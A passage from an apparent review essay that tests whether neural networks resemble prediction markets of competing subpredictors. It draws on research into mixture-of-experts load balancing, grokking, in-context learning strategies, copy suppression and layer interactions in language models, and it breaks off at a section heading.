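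Han and Zhong prove that if the scores stay fixed and the steps are small enough, every expert's load comes within E − 1 tokens of the target and stays there, where E is the number of experts. In their experiments, a layer with 64 experts processed about 262,000 tokens at a time and used six experts for each token, so the target was about 24,600 tokens per expert and the margin was only 63. Scores change constantly in real training, so this result describes an ideal case.

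They also trained 216 language models with a billion weights each and compared the best model from each balancing method. The model trained with the auxiliary loss had the most even load but the worst predictions, with a prediction loss of 3.690, compared with 3.654 for DeepSeek's biases. A variant whose steps shrink during training had the best predictions, with a loss of 3.646, but the least even load.

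These prices ration space and do not reward accuracy. *Affinity Is Not Enough* points out that DeepSeek's biases track how often the router selects an expert, not how well the expert predicts. Two experts selected equally often get the same adjustment even if one improves the forecast and the other harms it. In a betting market, a trader with better information gains wealth and influence. An expert that becomes more useful and attracts more tokens instead faces a higher charge, so the router selects it less often than it otherwise would. Nobody receives the charge, so it cannot build up into a budget.

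The details of these systems fit that purpose. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, balances the load across chips as well as across experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the experts on one chip may have unequal loads as long as the chips' totals are close. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines the biases with a slight penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. Its first few mixture layers replace router scores with a fixed formula based on the token's identity, so the same token always goes to the same experts. Experts in these layers cannot win or lose tokens, so a mixture layer can be useful without competition.

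### Explicit congestion prices

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) openly use the language of prices in *PMR*, short for Prototype-Mediated Routing. An ordinary router scores each expert directly from the token. PMR's router first calculates how strongly the token matches each of a set of prototypes, which are learned reference patterns shared by all the experts. A table gives each prototype's preference score for each expert. The router averages those scores, weighted by the strength of the matches, and selects the experts with the highest averages.

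Each expert has a congestion price, which the router subtracts from the expert's entries in the table. After each training step, the program compares the expert's share of the tokens with a tolerance band around an equal share. With four experts, the band might run from 22.5 to 27.5 percent. An expert with 40 percent of the tokens is then 12.5 points above the band, and its price rises in proportion to that excess. An expert with 15 percent is 7.5 points below the band, and its price falls. DeepSeek's bias would move by the same small step however large the imbalance was.

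Wang and colleagues trained three pairs of small language models, with between 0.43 and 1.18 billion weights. PMR improved average accuracy on seven standard tests by 1.54, 2.65 and 1.45 percentage points. For the smallest model, the researchers also separated the effect of the prices from that of the prototypes. Average accuracy was 37.83 percent with an ordinary router, 38.78 with prototypes and an auxiliary loss, and 39.37 with prototypes and prices. The prices added 0.59 points on average but lowered the scores on three of the seven tests, so this is modest evidence that they are better than an auxiliary loss.

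The effect on the load was clearer. When the researchers set the prices to zero in two of the finished models, the load became less even in every layer. They also switched off each of the 64 experts in one model in turn. In most cases this lowered the model's score on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but it tended to raise the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The prices do not reflect these effects, because they depend only on how many tokens each expert receives and stay fixed during testing.

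### A search for congestion in a trained model

Even when a model has no explicit prices, its router might have learned to behave as if it had them. Mouzouni (2026), in *Congestion or Temperature?*, tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B with a congestion game, a standard model of how people choose between roads when traffic slows everyone down. The tokens are the drivers and the experts are the roads. Expert i has a quality qᵢ, and a token that uses it pays a cost of γ times μᵢ, the expert's share of the load. The congestion coefficient γ measures how strongly crowding discourages use. In equilibrium, each expert's load is proportional to

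exp((qᵢ − γμᵢ)/λ),

where λ sets how evenly tokens would spread out without any congestion.

Congestion is hard to tell apart from temperature, a number that divides every score before softmax, because increasing either one makes the shares more even. Mouzouni proves that when the load is nearly even across M experts, the game gives almost the same loads as a softmax with temperature λ + γ/M. With 64 experts and λ = 1, a congestion coefficient γ of 16 has about the same effect as raising the temperature to 1.25. An analyst who sees only the loads can estimate the combined temperature but can't tell how much of it comes from congestion.

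Mouzouni measured the loads in all 16 layers at 14 points in OLMoE's training, from step 5,000 to the released model, which gives 224 cases. Mouzouni used the router's average probability for an expert as its load and the router's average score for that expert as its quality, then fitted the temperature and the congestion coefficient together, without allowing negative congestion. The best fit had zero congestion in all 224 cases except the last layer at step 5,000, where the coefficient was 0.22. A different fitting method gave some congestion in 24 cases, but including it reduced the error by at most 0.0019.

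An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, reported a very different result, with congestion rising from 14 to between 36 and 39 during training and later falling from 27 to 9. Mouzouni withdrew this finding in November 2026 because it came from a flaw in the method. Adding the same number to every expert's score does not change which experts the router selects or how it weights them, so it should not change the estimate. It did change the original method's estimate, because that method divided the scores by their average size. At step 25,000, the estimate was 31.5 with the scores unchanged, 76.0 after adding 0.5 to each score, and 46.8 after adding 1. The original method also found congestion of up to 11.5 in simulated routers that had none. The corrected methods give the same estimate after any such shift.

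The corrected result does not rule out congestion. Mouzouni calls it "not identified", meaning that the data cannot separate its effect from that of temperature. Raising the congestion coefficient from 0 to 10 and refitting the temperature changed the error by at most 0.031, while two samples of text from the same model differed by 0.096 on the same measure. A substantial amount of congestion could therefore go unnoticed. Training could also have built the pressure toward an even load into the router's scores, and the fit would miss it because it treats those scores as the experts' quality.

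Mouzouni also studied only one model, using 50 short texts totaling 673 tokens, or about a page of writing. Averaging over the texts may hide a response to crowding that would be visible token by token.

The temperature that best related the average scores to the loads fell from 0.95 to 0.90 by step 25,000, then rose to 1.08 in the released model. The balance of the load hardly changed over the same period. At every checkpoint, the busiest expert handled between 4.0 and 4.4 times an equal share, averaged across layers.

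This result does not support the market hypothesis, but it does not refute it either. Even a clear finding of congestion would have shown only that the router avoids crowded experts. A test for a market in predictions would have to measure whether experts gain influence when they predict well, which the congestion game cannot do because it has no variable for accuracy.

### What the experts specialize in

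Traders can profit by specializing in what they know best, so what experts specialize in is relevant to the market comparison. Researchers disagree about this. Some studies found experts for broad topics such as biology or programming, while others found that the router mostly responds to individual tokens or grammar.

Herbst and colleagues argue that both descriptions miss the real pattern. For each expert, they collected texts in which it contributed heavily to the residual stream, then had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. Another language model used the description to pick out further texts in which the expert was active. Its accuracy score was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, for most of the hundreds of experts tested. Many descriptions were of narrow tasks. One expert closes brackets in mathematical formatting code, another completes chemical and biological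 word endings such as "-ine" and "-ase", and a third handles the names of Iranian provinces and counties.

They also checked whether the experts affect predictions in the way the descriptions suggest. For instance, an expert for common idioms should promote "room" after "the elephant in the". For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote 20 such prompts and ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each one raised the logit of the expected word. The expert that the prompt was written for was among the top eight in most cases. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80 percent of the time.

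An expert that promotes "room" at the right moment is the closest thing in these layers to a subpredictor. It is an identified part of the network, and it affects the same target that the whole network predicts. It also resembles a niche trader, since it has no effect on most questions. However, a niche trader decides when to bet, while an expert contributes only when the router selects it.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a different resolution by examining the neurons inside the experts. They studied six models, four of them from the Qwen family, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each subject, they selected the 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples on the same subject shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples on different subjects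 shared 15 to 24 percent. Random selections would share about 6 percent. The neurons therefore specialize by subject, but which ones contribute most also depends on the form of the task. Multiple-choice questions and free writing on similar material shared only about 35 percent of their most important neurons.

The boundaries between experts match this specialization only partly. Depending on the model, 13 to 23 percent of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons specific to a given subject, and together they contained 66 to 83 percent of those neurons. The router also sent these experts a larger combined share of tokens from their subject than from other subjects, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts also contained neurons for other subjects. Some of the overlap between subjects came from common tokens that appear in all of them, which helps explain why earlier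 studies found routing by token.

Zhou and colleagues also followed these neurons through training. The ranking of experts by importance stayed fairly stable from one checkpoint to the next, while the ranking of neurons inside them kept changing. A market model that assigns credit only to whole experts could therefore miss much of what the network was learning. If language models do contain subpredictors, one expert may contain several of them, and others may be spread across many experts, so a search that treats each expert as one trader may misidentify them.

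## Training experiments: one way of predicting displacing another

In a market, better predictors gain influence over time, so training is a natural place to look for one in a neural network. Some small networks seem to fit this pattern, learning one method of predicting and later replacing it with another. Researchers often call this a competition, but it resembles a market only if influence passes between the methods roughly as money passes between traders.

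### Grokking

The best-known example is grokking, which researchers first reported in 2021. A small network quickly learns to answer all its training examples correctly but does little or no better than guessing on new ones. After a long period of further training with almost no visible change, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises, often to 100 percent. The usual explanation is that the network first memorizes the answers and later learns the rule behind them.

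In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for both methods inside a network. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of three of them, always in the same positions, and the network had to learn the positions from 1,000 examples. Changing the sign of any one of those three numbers changes the sign of the answer, and the other 37 have no effect.

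The network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers removed as many as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. After grokking, only six neurons remained in three of the five training runs and eight in the other two. Far more remained before grokking. Six or eight is about what the rule requires. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so a network can use one neuron to detect each, and Merrill and colleagues also worked out a version that needs only six.

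They then tracked the norm of each neuron's weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The neurons that eventually took over had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before the change. Their average norm then grew rapidly, while that of the other neurons slowly shrank and those neurons became worse at reproducing the network's predictions. Merrill and colleagues concluded that a dense subnetwork and a sparse one compete, and that the sparse one eventually dominates.

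The early method sometimes goes beyond memorization. In a second experiment, networks learning a form of addition answered some new questions correctly before grokking. The proportion they got right matched the share of questions that one can answer by swapping the two numbers in a memorized sum. A network that uses a memorized 3 + 5 to answer 5 + 3 has already learned a small part of the rule.

### Circuit efficiency

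Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an explanation for the takeover that depends on weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalizes large weights. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 3 to produce a certain logit, and a generalizing circuit needs only 2. If the penalty is half the squared norm, it is 4.5 for the memorizing circuit and 2 for the generalizing one. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, so training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. Grokking occurs if the more efficient circuit also develops more slowly.

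A simple model has these properties. It contains two fixed tables of answers, which agree on every training example and disagree on new ones. The network's logits are

w_G × (generalizing table) + w_M × (memorizing table),

and gradient descent adjusts the two strengths, w_G and w_M. When the generalizing table was more efficient but slower to gain strength, the model grokked. When it was less efficient, it never took over. When both gained strength at the same speed, the model generalized without a delay.

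In the theory, efficiency also depends on the amount of training data. A rule works for any number of examples, but a memorizing circuit needs a larger norm to store each new one. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113.

1. The norm needed for a given logit should grow with the dataset for memorizing circuits but not for generalizing ones. It did, although the results varied considerably between runs.
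2. A network that has grokked should lose the rule if training continues on a small enough part of the data. Accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100 percent to near zero, with a sharp threshold in the size of the part.
3. The strength of weight decay should not affect how much accuracy the network loses, and it made almost no difference.
4. Near the critical size, the two circuits might share control of the answers. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with partial accuracy, such as 83 percent. The theory allowed this result but did not require it.

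These are impressive results for a theory of grokking, but they do not describe a betting market. Both circuits answer the training examples correctly. Two traders who forecast the right answers with equal confidence earn the same return, so their shares of the wealth never change. The generalizing circuit is better only on new examples, and it would earn nothing from those because they are not used in training.

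One circuit takes over because of weight decay, not because the gradient favors its forecasts. In the simple model, if the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, a small increase in either circuit's strength lowers the loss at the same rate, 0.01 per unit. Merrill and colleagues likewise attribute the shrinking of their network to weight decay, which dominates once the error on the training examples is close to zero. A market could imitate this by charging traders for their size, like the rent that Qi and colleagues charged their language-model agents, but the rent rather than the bets would then determine which traders took over.

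Weight decay is not the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. They note that their account assumes two clearly separate groups of circuits, whereas they expect realistic networks to contain many kinds that differ widely in speed and efficiency.

### Later evidence on grokking

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) supports the idea that learning a rule and memorizing compete on speed. The task was division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around to zero at a chosen prime. With a prime of 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which wraps around to 3. Song and Ye measured how long networks of different sizes took to learn this operation and to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information. Small networks learned the rule faster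 than they could memorize, so they generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize everything. Larger networks memorized faster, and beyond a certain size they consistently grokked.

The experiment covered ten datasets, each based on a different prime number. Ranking the datasets by the network size at which the two times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent smaller than the crossing point. The two times came from separate training runs on different data, so their relationship to grokking shows that speed matters, but does not show that two circuits compete inside one network.

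Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, challenge the emphasis on norm. They took a network that had grokked, kept the 40 percent of its connections with the largest weights, reset those weights to their original random values and trained it again. The delay before it generalized almost disappeared. Full networks with equally small starting norms did not generalize faster, and neither did networks with equally few connections chosen by other methods. The researchers also turned a memorizing network into a generalizing one only by removing connections. These results suggest that much of the delay is spent finding the right connections. They are compatible with competition, but the norm alone can't determine how long grokking takes.

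*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes how a network could shift from memorizing to generalizing without any competition. Many more settings of the weights generalize than memorize, so a network that moves among equally good solutions is likely to end up at one that generalizes. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports "fake grokking", in which accuracy rises late but the circuit that researchers usually find in such cases is absent. A late rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that one circuit has replaced another.

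### In-context learning as a mixture of two predictors

A stronger test would specify the two forecasts exactly and compare them with the network's own. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which studies in-context learning, a trained network's ability to learn from examples in its input without changing its weights. In three settings, they trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of D tasks, with D ranging from 4 to 4,096.

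- In the urn setting, each task is an urn with its own mixture of colored balls. The network sees a series of balls from one urn and predicts the next.
- In the regression setting, each task is a hidden list of numbers, w. The network sees inputs x with outputs y, where y is the sum of the products of w and x, plus noise. It then predicts y for a new x.
- In the classification setting, the network sees noisy versions of several items, each with a label of 0 or 1. It then predicts the label of another noisy version of one of them.

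Wurgaft and colleagues defined two ideal predictors for each setting. The memorizing predictor, M, assumes that the sequence comes from one of the D training tasks. Its forecast is

M(next) = p(task 1 | sequence) × f₁(next) + … + p(task D | sequence) × f_D(next),

where f_d is the forecast for someone who knows that task d is the right one. The generalizing predictor, G, takes the same kind of average over every task that the researchers could have drawn, including those outside the collection.

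Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 80 percent red and the other 30 percent red. A sequence of three red balls and one blue has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the first urn and 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189 under the second. After seeing this sequence, the memorizing predictor therefore gives the first urn a weight of 0.84 and forecasts red with probability 0.72. This is also the price in a Kelly market with one trader per urn, if both traders start each sequence with equal wealth. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each color and rescales, so it forecasts red with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67.

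In regression, M weights each known list of numbers by exp(−E_d/(2σ²)), where E_d is the sum of the squared errors that list d makes on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. G uses a standard method called ridge regression, which estimates the hidden list as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. In classification, M compares the new item with every item in the training collection, while G compares it only with the items in the current sequence. Both give more weight to the labels of closer matches.

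The networks mostly behaved like one predictor or the other. Networks trained on few tasks soon resembled M, and those trained on many tasks resembled G for most of training. Those trained on an intermediate number first resembled G and later M, so they lost much of their ability to handle new tasks. Researchers call this transient in-context learning. The order is the reverse of that in grokking, where memorization comes first.

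### A rule for the weights

To predict the networks' behavior, Wurgaft and colleagues combined the two predictors in a linear pool:

forecast = p × M + (1 − p) × G.

The weight p depends on N, the amount of training, and on the number of tasks, through the rule

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is the average loss of G on the training tasks minus that of M. It is usually positive, because M knows which tasks can occur. ΔK is a penalty for the greater complexity of M:

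ΔK = ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements the predictor. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compressors and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. M stores every training task, so its file grows with D.

The power 1 − α arises because a network's loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of training, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the loss at step n exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to n^(−α), the sum of these excesses over N steps grows roughly as N^(1−α). The rule uses this sum as the effective number of examples.

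Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.05 and ΔK = 5. After 2,500 steps, the right side of the rule is 50 × 0.05 − 5 = −2.5, so M has a weight of about 8 percent. The two predictors have equal weights after 10,000 steps, and M has more than 99 percent after 40,000. If a larger collection of tasks doubled ΔK to 10 and left ΔL unchanged, the weights would become equal after 40,000 steps, so the network would take four times as long to switch to memorizing.

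The rule has three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' outputs, without looking at the weights. They used 80 percent of the combinations of N and D for fitting and kept the rest to check the fit. They repeated this for 72 versions of the experiments, each with 11 training runs.

In regression, the rule explained an average of 97 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions. The average rank correlation in the urn setting was 0.97, and in classification the predictions agreed 92 percent of the time. The rule also correctly predicted that the time before a network switched to memorizing would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Removing any of the three numbers from the rule worsened the fit.

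The rule failed in some cases. Early in training, the networks resembled neither predictor, so the researchers applied the rule only after a minimum amount of training. In three classification experiments, the rule underestimated how much networks with few tasks memorized, and the researchers corrected this by multiplying the program length of G by five. Many networks also stopped moving toward M before they reached it. Gradually reducing the step size of gradient descent helped, but not reliably. In one regression experiment, this reduction worked when the step size took 500 steps to reach its maximum but not when it took 5,000.

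### The rule compared with betting

In a market with only M and G as traders, the rule for wealth is very similar. The Kelly update divides by the same price for both traders, so the price cancels in the ratio of their wealth. After N examples,

log(W_M / W_G) = N × ΔL + log(starting W_M / starting W_G).

| | Kelly market | Rule of Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of M | Its share of the wealth | Its weight, p |
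| Average gain per example | ΔL | ΔL |
| Examples that count after N | N | γ × N^(1−α) |
| Starting position | Any division of wealth | −ΔK, which favors short programs |
| Combined forecast | Average weighted by wealth | Average weighted by p and 1 − p |

The complexity penalty corresponds to unequal starting wealth. With ΔK = 5, M starts with about 0.7 percent of the money. Market rules do not by themselves give simple traders more money at the start, so someone would have to divide it that way in advance. Wurgaft and colleagues take the preference for simplicity from other research on neural networks rather than deriving it from competition. Networks with wider layers had a lower fitted β, which corresponds to a more equal starting division.

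This handicap applies only once, so steady winnings eventually overcome it. Weight decay is more like rent because it applies at every step, and it can keep an inefficient circuit weak permanently. In an earlier experiment that Varma and colleagues cite, in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it.

The discount on later examples has no natural counterpart in betting. Kelly bettors give the 10,000th example the same weight as the first, so with the numbers above, M would catch up after 100 examples instead of 10,000. If all traders staked the same small fraction of the Kelly bet, the price would still be the average weighted by wealth, but money would move more slowly. To match the rule, that fraction would have to keep shrinking, since with α = 0.5 the 10,000th example counts only a hundredth as much as the first. Traders have no obvious reason to become so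 cautious, but the discount makes sense for a network that learns less from each additional example.

The rule comes close to passing the budget test as a description, since a predictor with a lower loss gains influence. But p is the same for every sequence at a given point in training, and it doesn't change within a sequence, even when one predictor does much better than the other. M and G are also fixed formulas that don't respond to the combined forecast. The rule therefore has the same form as a single Bayesian reasoner's calculation with the evidence discounted, which is how Wurgaft and colleagues interpret it.

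### Whether the two predictors exist inside the network

A good fit to a mixture of M and G does not show that a network calculates M and G separately. In regression, for example, if M estimates one hidden number as 2, G estimates it as 3, and p is 0.6, the mixture predicts 0.6 × 2x + 0.4 × 3x = 2.4x. A network that calculated only the single estimate 2.4 would produce the same output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how a transformer weights different solutions internally.

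Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for such predictors inside a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence moved among ten states according to one of K tables of transition probabilities. A network could memorize the tables or estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. Either method could use how often each state occurred or how often one state followed another, which gives four predictors. During parts of training, the network's forecasts closely matched one or another of the four.

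To find the circuits, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with an average and measured how much the forecast changed. They found a different circuit for each of the four predictors. The circuits for the two predictors that use pairs of states both start with a first layer that looks at the previous state. The generalizing circuit then finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. The memorizing circuit summarizes the whole sequence, uses the summary to identify the right table, and retrieves its probabilities.

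This is much better evidence for the forecast test than a match in behavior, because Gibson and colleagues located the computations. However, they traced one circuit for each period of training, so their results do not establish that a network between two periods holds two complete forecasts and averages them.

They attribute one boundary between memorizing and generalizing to a "kinetic competition between subcircuits", meaning the circuit that forms faster takes over first. When K is above this boundary, the network learns to generalize before it memorizes. They also found signs of a second, higher boundary, above which the network apparently cannot store the tables reliably and keeps generalizing indefinitely. In Wurgaft and colleagues' rule, which has no such limit, M eventually wins whenever it has a lower loss, just as a trader with better forecasts eventually gets the money, however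 small its initial budget.

### Rivals that help each other form

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that two rival methods can depend on the same components. Their two-layer transformer received two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a third image. One of the first two images always showed the same character as the third, and each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could solve the task in two ways. It could find the matching image and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Or it could learn which label belonged to the character and copy that label from wherever it appeared in the input.

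The researchers swapped the two labels in the input to find out which method determined the network's answer. A network that matches images then gives the swapped label, and one that relies on memory gives the original. The network matched images early in training. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and memory gradually took over.

The second layer, which copies a label to the output, hardly changed during the takeover. When the researchers replaced it with the version from the end of training, the network behaved almost the same at every stage after the initial learning. The change occurred in the first layer, which stopped linking each label to the image before it. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the balance between the methods stopped changing.

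The slower method even helped the faster one appear. On data that only image matching could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory. Second layers from networks trained on data that only memory could solve also worked, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Image matching no longer appeared when the layers came from networks in which the memory method had fully formed.

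A small mathematical model reproduces this pattern. It has four adjustable lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. Image matching uses a, b and c, while memory uses d, b and c. The loss is

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × |a|² × |d|²,

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two methods. The last term makes it costly to keep both a and d, which represents the competition in the first layer. The shared lists b and c represent the second layer. Image matching develops first because a is much shorter than d. But a positive μ means that image matching alone can't bring the loss to zero, so a later shrinks back toward zero and memory takes over.

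In the model, image matching lasts if μ is zero. Singh and colleagues tried to reproduce this in a real network by making the matching image identical to the third image, which removes the disadvantage of matching different drawings of a character. Image matching then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer model.

Memorization can similarly build on the rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5 percent of the training sums. Early in training, it predicted the correct first digit even for those sums, and it memorized the wrong answers later. After training, the researchers converted the residual stream partway through the network into logits. For the sums with wrong answers, this intermediate prediction still favored the correct digit about half the time, and the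 final layer changed it to the memorized digit.

A second network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", and its training data again included some wrong answers. When the researchers removed information about the mentor's identity from the network, the network also became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized. A lookup from question to answer would not depend on the mentor's identity. Du and colleagues also found that the circuits for memorized and correct answers overlapped heavily.

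In the addition network, the late layers receive a forecast from the earlier layers and change it for a few questions, somewhat like a trader who sees a price and bets against it. The resemblance to a market is only partial, because the earlier layers cannot adjust in response while the network is producing that answer. The memorized answer also depends on the calculation it overrides, so the two are not independent predictions.

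The shared second layer in Singh and colleagues' network is even harder to describe as betting. In a bet, one trader gains what the other loses, so neither has a reason to build something its rival needs. The second layer is more like a supplier to two competing firms, which would fit a market for goods better than a prediction market. But firms pay their suppliers, and nothing in the network corresponds to that payment. Backpropagation adjusts the shared layer to reduce the whole network's loss, regardless of which method benefits.

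## Interventions on trained networks

Researchers can study how a trained language model makes predictions by switching off or strengthening one part of it and measuring how the prediction changes. Such experiments have found three behaviors that can look like trading: some parts push the prediction in opposite directions, some respond to the prediction so far, and some make up for missing parts.

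### Measuring one component's push

An attention layer consists of several heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the heads in a layer work independently and that each adds its output to the residual stream. Feed-forward layers also add their output to the stream, and this output can be divided into contributions from single neurons.

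A network computes its logits from the sum of its components' outputs, so researchers can hold normalization at its measured value and calculate how much one component adds to each token's logit. This is the component's direct effect. To find its total effect, they use ablation, which means running the network again with the component's output replaced by zeros, by its average output, or by its output for an unrelated text.

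If later components did not respond to an ablation, removing a head would lower the correct token's logit by the amount the head directly adds to it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3.

Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers as an ensemble of predictors whose outputs are summed. One predicts each token from the token before it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The others adjust that prediction using that preceding token and one earlier token. In deeper networks, attention heads can also take the outputs of earlier heads as input, so the predictors are no longer independent.

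### Stored facts against the prompt

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave a model prompts that contradicted facts it had learned in training. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could complete it with the stored fact, "Apple", or repeat "Google". GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights, favored the prompt's answer in 96 percent of 10,000 such prompts.

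Several heads in the later layers raised the logit of the prompt's answer relative to that of the true answer. Two heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, lowered it, and together they accounted for about 70 percent of the total effect in that direction. Multiplying these two heads' attention to the prompt's answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4 to 50 percent. The same change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised its share from 30 to 50 percent.

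The two opposing heads attend to the word "Google" and lower its logit by about 1.1 each, which requires no information about who made the iPhone. They do not promote "Apple", but lowering the logit of "Google" can still make "Apple" the more likely answer. Suppose the logit of "Google" is 1 higher than that of "Apple", which makes "Google" about 2.7 times as likely. If two heads lower the logit of "Google" by 2 in total, "Apple" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "Google", although neither head has raised the logit of "Apple". In market terms, the heads are sellers of "Google" rather than buyers of "Apple", so an observer can't read a rival forecast from them.

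Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that they depend heavily on the prompts. When they turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time without any intervention. Much of the original advantage for "Google" therefore came from repeating a sentence word for word. More than half the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of those products' names contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". On most other topics, strengthening the same two heads was less effective, and the model still usually gave the prompt's answer.

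In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, researchers found only one head that strongly favored the prompt's answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Either the conflict involves many more components in this model or the method misses the important ones. Either way, the small opposing groups in GPT-2 are not a reliable guide to other models.

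### Suppression as a bet against the price

The head L10H7 has a similar effect on ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

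To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, the researchers restricted the head to lowering the logits of the words in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. The restricted head kept 76.9 percent of its original effect on the model's predictions across a large collection of web text.

Copy suppression resembles a bet against an overpriced outcome. L10H7 acts mainly on words that earlier components have already made likely, so it responds to something like a price, as the price test requires. A niche trader, by contrast, places the same order at every price. L11H10 also suppresses copied words, but it suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already lowered that word's probability, just as a second seller has less reason to sell once the first has brought the price down.

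However, a trader sells because the price is above its own estimate of the probability, and nobody has found such an estimate in attention head L10H7. McDougall and colleagues could not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. The head's behavior may just be a general correction for a common mistake.

Training can develop such a correction because it lowers the loss. Suppose earlier layers give a copied word a probability of 0.99, but it is right only 90 percent of the time. If the remaining 0.01 always goes to the one alternative, the average loss is about 0.47. Lowering the copied word's probability to 0.90 reduces the loss to about 0.33. Backpropagation can train any later component to make this change, even if the component earns nothing from it.

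McDougall and colleagues found that most heads made GPT-2 small more overconfident, while head L10H7 stood out for reducing overconfidence. They caution that this may be a side effect; the head may instead form because early layers learn to copy words too readily. Neither explanation requires the network to resemble a market of competing subpredictors.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the idea of a correction. They gave six Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", and converted the residual stream into logits after each layer. In the four smaller models, the right name's lead over the wrong one peaked before the output and then fell. In the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, the lead was greatest at the output.

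Suppression was also weaker in the larger models, at about 25 percent of the final lead in the model with 410 million weights and about 5 percent in the one with 12 billion. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models overshoot less and so need less correction. If capable networks relied on internal bets against overrated answers, one might expect suppression to persist as they improve. But the trend comes from one task, and other kinds of opposition could replace suppression.

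A broader kind of opposition does occur in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighboring layers in seven model families using cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, so each layer partly cancelled the previous layer's output. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. When the researchers increased one layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion.

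A trader who sells more as the price rises behaves similarly. But the effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which mostly build up intermediate information rather than the forecast. The next layer also canceled some parts of the output almost completely while reinforcing others. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For instance, the token "202" in "1,808,202" could belong to a number in the hundreds, thousands or millions. They have not tested this directly. If it is right, the layers are determining what the input means rather than betting on the next token.

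### Other components filling a gap

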